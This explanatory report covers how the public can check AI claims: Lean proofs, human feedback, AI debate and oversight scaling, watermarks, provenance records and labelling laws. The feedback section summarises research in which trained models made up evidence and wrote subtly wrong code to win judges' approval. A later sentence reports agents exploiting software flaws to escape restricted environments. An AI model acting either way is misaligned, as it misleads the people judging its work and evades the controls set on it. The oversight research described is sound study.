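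The Riemann proof was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state the result. Mathlib lacked most of the definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. In the Lean proof that the company Axiom announced, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post says the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem with them.

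Lean proofs can also openly assume results that nobody has proved in Lean. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but the proof takes three outside results as axioms, as Axiom had disclosed. Someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

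OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, released in October 2026, are a more typical case. Only 40% to 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's figures. Of the 290 results with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

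Three of the manuscripts contained a sign error, and OpenAI has retracted them. None of the three had Lean code. Xena expected the other papers' code to pass, but by 12 November nobody had run the necessary tests on many of them.

A manuscript without code needs an expert to read it, or an AI to translate it into Lean so that it can be checked. The time this translation takes is falling fast. In August 2025 a mathematician said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a single textbook page could take days or weeks. By September 2026 Anthropic had produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

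In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. If a definition in a widely used library is wrong, every theorem built on that definition will be about the wrong thing, and proof-checking software won't detect the error. As AI writes more of the proofs, people's most important job may be checking the definitions.

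### The enzyme dispute and questions outside mathematics

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in the New York Times.

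This dispute mixes two claims, one about how the enzymes behave and one about who deserves the credit. Other laboratories can check the first by repeating the experiments, which takes equipment and time but does not require trusting Anthropic or the Copenhagen group. Since those experiments would not show who deserves the credit, someone would have to look at dated laboratory notes and at what the scientists had told Claude before it made its suggestions.

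Lean couldn't settle either claim, because it can only check what follows from given assumptions. Most public questions are about whether the assumptions are true. Suppose a city wants to know whether a toll will reduce traffic. Lean can confirm that if 10,000 cars enter each day and the toll keeps 10% of them away, 9,000 will remain, but it can't determine whether the toll will keep away 10% or only 2%.

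The same problem arises when investigators want to know who was behind a cyberattack. They might argue that the attack came from a certain server, that one group controlled the server and that the group works for a government. The conclusion follows perfectly from the three premises. But if each premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only:

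0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Even if an AI made an argument's logic flawless, the conclusion could be only slightly more likely than not if the premises were uncertain. The AI could help more by finding better evidence for the premises, such as server records that investigators had missed. The public would then depend on whoever holds those records and on whether anyone could have altered them.

Sometimes good evidence exists but outsiders can't see it, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The claims it supports may be quite simple, but the public can't check them without access to the evidence, and a more intelligent reader would be no better off.

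### When human approval rewards wrong answers

AI companies have often relied on people's opinions for questions whose answers can't be checked mechanically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but it may reward answers that merely look good when they can't.

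In 2024 Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people can spot a model's wrong answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was right. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people judged more of their answers to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 points for the programs.

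Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had picked up habits that worked on judges who had little time. On the reading questions, they made up evidence or chose it selectively. Their programs were harder to read, and some were wrong but still passed the simple tests that people tried.

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of a model's answers are right and a judge approves 80% of the right ones. If she also approves 40% of the wrong ones, about 67% of the answers she approves are right. If her approval rate for wrong answers rises by 24 points, to 64%, that figure falls to about 56%, even though the model is as accurate as before.

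These models were small by the standards of 2026, and the judges had little time. People with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But as AI answers become longer and more specialised, even a day could be too little time for an expert to catch the errors in them.

### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The previous experiments on persuasion mostly had a single AI arguing one side, and true claims had no consistent advantage over false ones. In a debate, an AI that lies faces an opponent with a reason to expose the lie.

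Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a long story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted and a program marked as genuine.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
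| A weaker AI model | 48% | 76% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. That is encouraging, because Wen's team saw the opposite when it trained single models to win approval. But the answer lay in a text, and a program could guarantee that a quotation came from it. Judges often wouldn't have that advantage outside the experiment.

Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see the whole question, and found mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. A judge who can't follow a proof may also be unable to follow an argument about it.

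Later work has tested debate on claims closer to those Hinton worries about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after talking to one. Even people who began with sceptical views became somewhat more accurate. The gains were much smaller than in Khan's experiment, perhaps because people already had opinions about the claims. Scientists already knew the answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate would work on questions that no human can answer.

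*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens as the AI under supervision pulls further ahead. The researchers had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and rated all the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, the weaker player's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about 9%. With the same gap in general ability, the weaker supervisor succeeded in 52% of debates, about 14% of games of social deception, 10% of attempts to find a hidden weakness in a program, and about 9% of war games. Debate favours the weaker side more than the other games do, but a supervisor that fails nearly half the time isn't reliable enough to decide what the public should believe. The games were played between AI models, so the exact figures may not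 apply to human supervisors.

A dishonest debater could also mislead a patient judge by presenting an argument with thousands of steps and one mistake that even its honest opponent can't find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can still win, but the guarantee holds only if the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its steps. Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, can easily find a single bad step among 17 million lines, but there is no equivalent program for checking an argument about what caused a recession.

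### Track records and intermediaries

People can also judge an AI by its record on questions whose answers they already know, as Narayanan's team did with unpublished research. If an AI answers n representative questions without a mistake, a common rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If an AI answers 300 questions without a mistake, its error rate on such questions is probably below 1%. That estimate applies to questions nobody can check only if they resemble the ones people can check. They may be harder, or the AI may have learned, as in Wen's experiment, to make its mistakes where judges don't look.

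Most people won't run Lean or keep score of an AI's answers, so they will rely on others to do it. A false report of a result would be easy to expose if many people could repeat the check. The public has to trust the checker much more if only one company or auditor can do it.

| Kind of claim | Check available | Whether the public must trust an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a complete Lean proof | Anyone with a suitable computer can run several checkers | Only a little, mainly experts who confirm what the statement means |
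| A theorem with an ordinary written proof | Specialists read it, or someone translates it into Lean | Yes, until a complete Lean proof exists |
| A laboratory result, such as how an enzyme behaves | Other laboratories repeat the experiment | Yes, but independent groups can contradict one another |
| Who made a discovery or carried out an attack | Dated records, witnesses and investigation | Yes, especially whoever holds the records |
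| How fast a company's AI is improving | An auditor examines internal data | Yes, almost completely if the evidence stays secret |
| Whether a public event took place | Visiting the place, or comparing independent sources | Usually, though people nearby can see for themselves |
| What a policy will do | Trials, and forecasters with a good record | Yes, and even the eventual outcome may be hard to interpret |
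| An AI's answer that no expert can follow | Debate between AI systems, and their record on similar questions | Yes, and the intermediary may not understand the answer either |

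## Whether proof of origin can work widely and in time

A record of where pictures, recordings and texts came from might still show which are real, even if their appearance no longer does. Companies can attach a signed record to a file, or hide a pattern called a watermark in the content itself. Without either, detection software can only estimate the content's origin from its style.

### Signed records

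The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Fortune (2025), its backers include Google, Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and Google's Pixel 10 phones support it. A C2PA record contains statements about a file, such as which camera or AI system made it and how someone edited it. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that writes these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

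When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. It puts the fingerprint in a record, which it signs with a secret key. A viewer's program recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature with the matching public key, and confirms that a trusted organisation has vouched for the signer. An editing program can add a signed statement about each change.

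If someone tampers with the record, the signature no longer matches. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the date a camera stores with each picture, has no such protection. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the C2PA fingerprint leaves out some parts of the file, so changes to those parts can go unnoticed.

A valid record proves less than many people assume. In the earlier example of a bank that seems to be stopping withdrawals, a record could show that the bank's press office signed the video, or that the footage of the queue is five years old, but not whether the bank has run out of money. A camera that signs its photos will also sign one of a staged scene. Viewers still have to decide how much to trust the signer, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains.

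The record is also easy to lose, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, often unintentionally. Many genuine pictures therefore have no record, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

### Watermarks in text

Copying and pasting text leaves any attached record behind, so a lasting mark has to be in the words. *BiMark* (2025) describes a method, introduced by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, in which a secret key randomly divides a model's vocabulary into preferred "green" words and the rest. The model then picks green words slightly more often than it would otherwise. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

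In text without the watermark, the number of green words varies by chance, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The test measures how far the count lies above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ (gamma) is the share of green words expected by chance, and g is the number found. With 200 words and a γ of 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green words. If there are 130, then:

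z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than 20 in a million unmarked texts of this length would contain that many green words. The test is much weaker for short or heavily edited text. The table assumes that 65% of the AI's words and 50% of a person's are green.

| Text | Green words | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, all by the AI | 130 | 4.2 |
| 40 words, all by the AI | 26 | 1.9 |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | 2.1 |
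| 800 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 460 | 4.2 |

About 2% of unmarked 200-word texts would contain 115 or more green words, so a z-score of 2.1 is weak evidence against an author. If someone rewrites half the words, the text must be four times as long to give the same certainty. Editing can do more damage than this because, in the original method, the green list depends on the preceding words, so changing one word can also change whether the next one counts as green.

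Anthropic is introducing a different kind of watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. When Google DeepMind tried the method on some Gemini users, their ratings of the answers didn't change significantly.

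A text watermark can be added only where there is a real choice between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a mark. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer choices and therefore carry less of the watermark. This also makes it harder for outsiders to verify a company's claim that it watermarks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial language model, describes a test that works without the watermark's key, but only where several words are likely to come next.

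Anthropic's key also can't detect another company's watermark. Someone with a text of unknown origin would have to try many detectors, each of which adds to the chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, independently of one another, a human text would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

Even when a detector correctly finds a watermark, that doesn't show that the text is dishonest or that the ideas came from AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry the mark after Claude tidied or translated them. Anthropic thinks light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A reporter's accurate article could therefore test positive after Claude translated it,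 and a false article written entirely by a person would test negative.

### Detectors that guess from style

Commercial detectors don't have the companies' keys, so they look for features common in AI writing, such as certain words and sentence patterns. The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study of the web wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages and caught 72% of AI texts. The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 texts.

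| Share written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 23 | 94% |
| 10% | 72 | 41 | 64% |
| 5% | 36 | 43 | 46% |
| 1% | 7 | 45 | 14% |

If AI wrote 5% of a school's essays, a teacher who punished every flagged student would punish more innocent students than guilty ones. A teacher can't correct for false alarms in a single essay the way researchers can across millions of pages.

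Detectors of fake pictures, sound and video have similar trouble. Ferrara notes that they become less reliable when files are compressed or re-encoded, as routinely happens when people share them. Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 experts, who rated detection tools about 3.4 out of 7 for effectiveness, the lowest of five countermeasures, and preferred provenance standards. The experts reasoned soundly that a new AI model can make a detector outdated overnight, whereas a signature doesn't depend on how convincing a fake looks.

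### How often platforms label AI content

Signed records help most people only if the sites they use read the records and display the result. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five large platforms, which labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 new items, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table combines Indicator's results with an explanation from IPTC, a news industry standards body that maintains a simpler, unsigned label for AI images.

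| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Records it seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC label |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC label and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC label |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC label |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC label, but not C2PA |

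Many of these failures come from incompatible software. Meta's AI tool used the IPTC label, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA. As a result, LinkedIn missed Meta's items, and Pinterest missed Google's. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both the IPTC label and C2PA data. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

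Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of items than it had five months earlier, though the two tests used different items. But all the items in the March test came from companies that had promised to help identify AI content. Someone who wants to deceive people can download and run an open model that adds no mark, so the figures probably overstate how often platforms would label deliberate fakes.

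Partial labelling can also mislead people who take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. Suppose half of the pictures in a feed are AI-made and platforms never label a genuine one by mistake. If they label a third of the AI pictures, 40% of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made. That share falls to 25% if they label two thirds, and to about 5% only if they label 95%.

The effect of labels on belief is less clear. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know AI made something. But people can scroll past a labelled video and still remember its claim. In the experiment described earlier, deepfakes hurt politicians even when viewers suspected the clips were fake. A label might also turn people away from accurate content, such as a real announcement that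 the bank makes with an AI presenter.

### What the laws require

Governments have begun to require labels, partly because voluntary promises produced such uneven results.

| Place | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI services add visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | New generative AI systems mark their output, and users of AI disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
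| EU | Systems already on the market before August 2026 mark their output | 2 December 2026 |
| California | AI services with over a million monthly users mark pictures, sound and video and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms display provenance records | 1 January 2027 |
| California | New models of camera and phone offer to write such records | 1 January 2028 |

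Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can read. The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave providers of older systems four extra months to comply. Article 50 also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that they must also disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

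The law doesn't require marks on content made before 2 August 2026, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing, according to GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a threshold for text watermarks of 200 tokens, about 150 words, because marking can harm the quality of very short texts, Uuk reports. Most social media posts are shorter than that. Article 50 applies only to those who make and use AI, so a platform that hosts a marked picture can lose the mark without breaking this rule. China's rules, and California's from 2027, address that problem directly.

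A company that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Poland's enforcement office, the first of its kind in the EU, opened on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It can inspect companies and order them to withdraw a system. But the EU's central AI Office generally handles enforcement when a company builds a chatbot on its own model, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. Common technical standards for the marks were still unfinished in December, so companies may comply in incompatible ways, as they did in Indicator's tests.

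Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies large enough for California's law to apply. Seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool. The test took place within days of the deadline, so it doesn't show how companies will behave once regulators start imposing fines.

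The laws have already had effects outside the places that passed them. Anthropic is marking Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. But no law can make someone add a mark to a model that already runs on a private computer. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that tracing content to its source fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers.

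### How many genuine pictures would need a record

Since some fakes will always lack a mark, another approach is to put records on genuine pictures and treat the rest with suspicion. How well this works depends on how many genuine pictures still have a valid record when people see them. Let f be the share of all pictures that are fake, and s the share of genuine pictures with a visible record. If fakes never have a valid record, then:

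share of unrecorded pictures that are fake = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

The table uses an f of 10%.

| Genuine pictures with a visible record | Unrecorded pictures that are fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

If 10% of all pictures are fake, a picture without a visible record is more likely fake than genuine once about 89% of genuine pictures have one. The threshold would be 57% if 30% of all pictures were fake, and 99% if only 1% were. Protecting the public by making fakes rarer therefore raises the share of genuine pictures that need records.

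Reaching 89% is harder than it looks, because a record can be lost at any stage. If 95% of cameras wrote records, 95% of uploads kept them and platforms displayed 95% of those, only 86% of genuine pictures would have a visible record. Some people, such as a witness filming soldiers in a dictatorship, also have good reasons not to leave a record. Viewers who dismissed everything without one would dismiss her evidence too.

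### Whether records can arrive before much better AI

Platforms could start reading and displaying records within months, because that mainly requires new software. Cameras take longer. If every phone sold from January 2028 wrote records by default and people replaced their phones every four years, about 90% of phones would write records by August 2031. Both assumptions are optimistic, since California's law covers only new models and many people keep their phones longer.

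On the fast timeline, with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, AI research could be largely automated before most phones write records of origin. If human-level AI arrives around 2050, as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects, people will have time to replace every phone several times. On either timeline, the records are already late for the fakes people can make now.

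Faster progress could also weaken the records. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws while trying to escape their restricted environments in autumn 2026. More capable AI might find flaws in cameras or signing services and help a forger steal a secret key. The forger could then sign fakes until someone noticed and the organisation that vouched for the key withdrew its approval. The same AI could help manufacturers find and fix such flaws first, but the fixes would reach only devices that still receive updates.

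Some institutions could benefit from signing their videos before the practice is widespread. If a central bank signed all its videos and told the public so, an unsigned video in its name would immediately be suspect. Newspapers, courts and election offices could do the same, provided that platforms kept the signatures attached or people could compare a clip with the original on an official website. The central bank's signatures would help people spot a fake announcement about a bank, but not check a bystander's video of the queue outside it. They would also do little for someone who distrusts the central bank.
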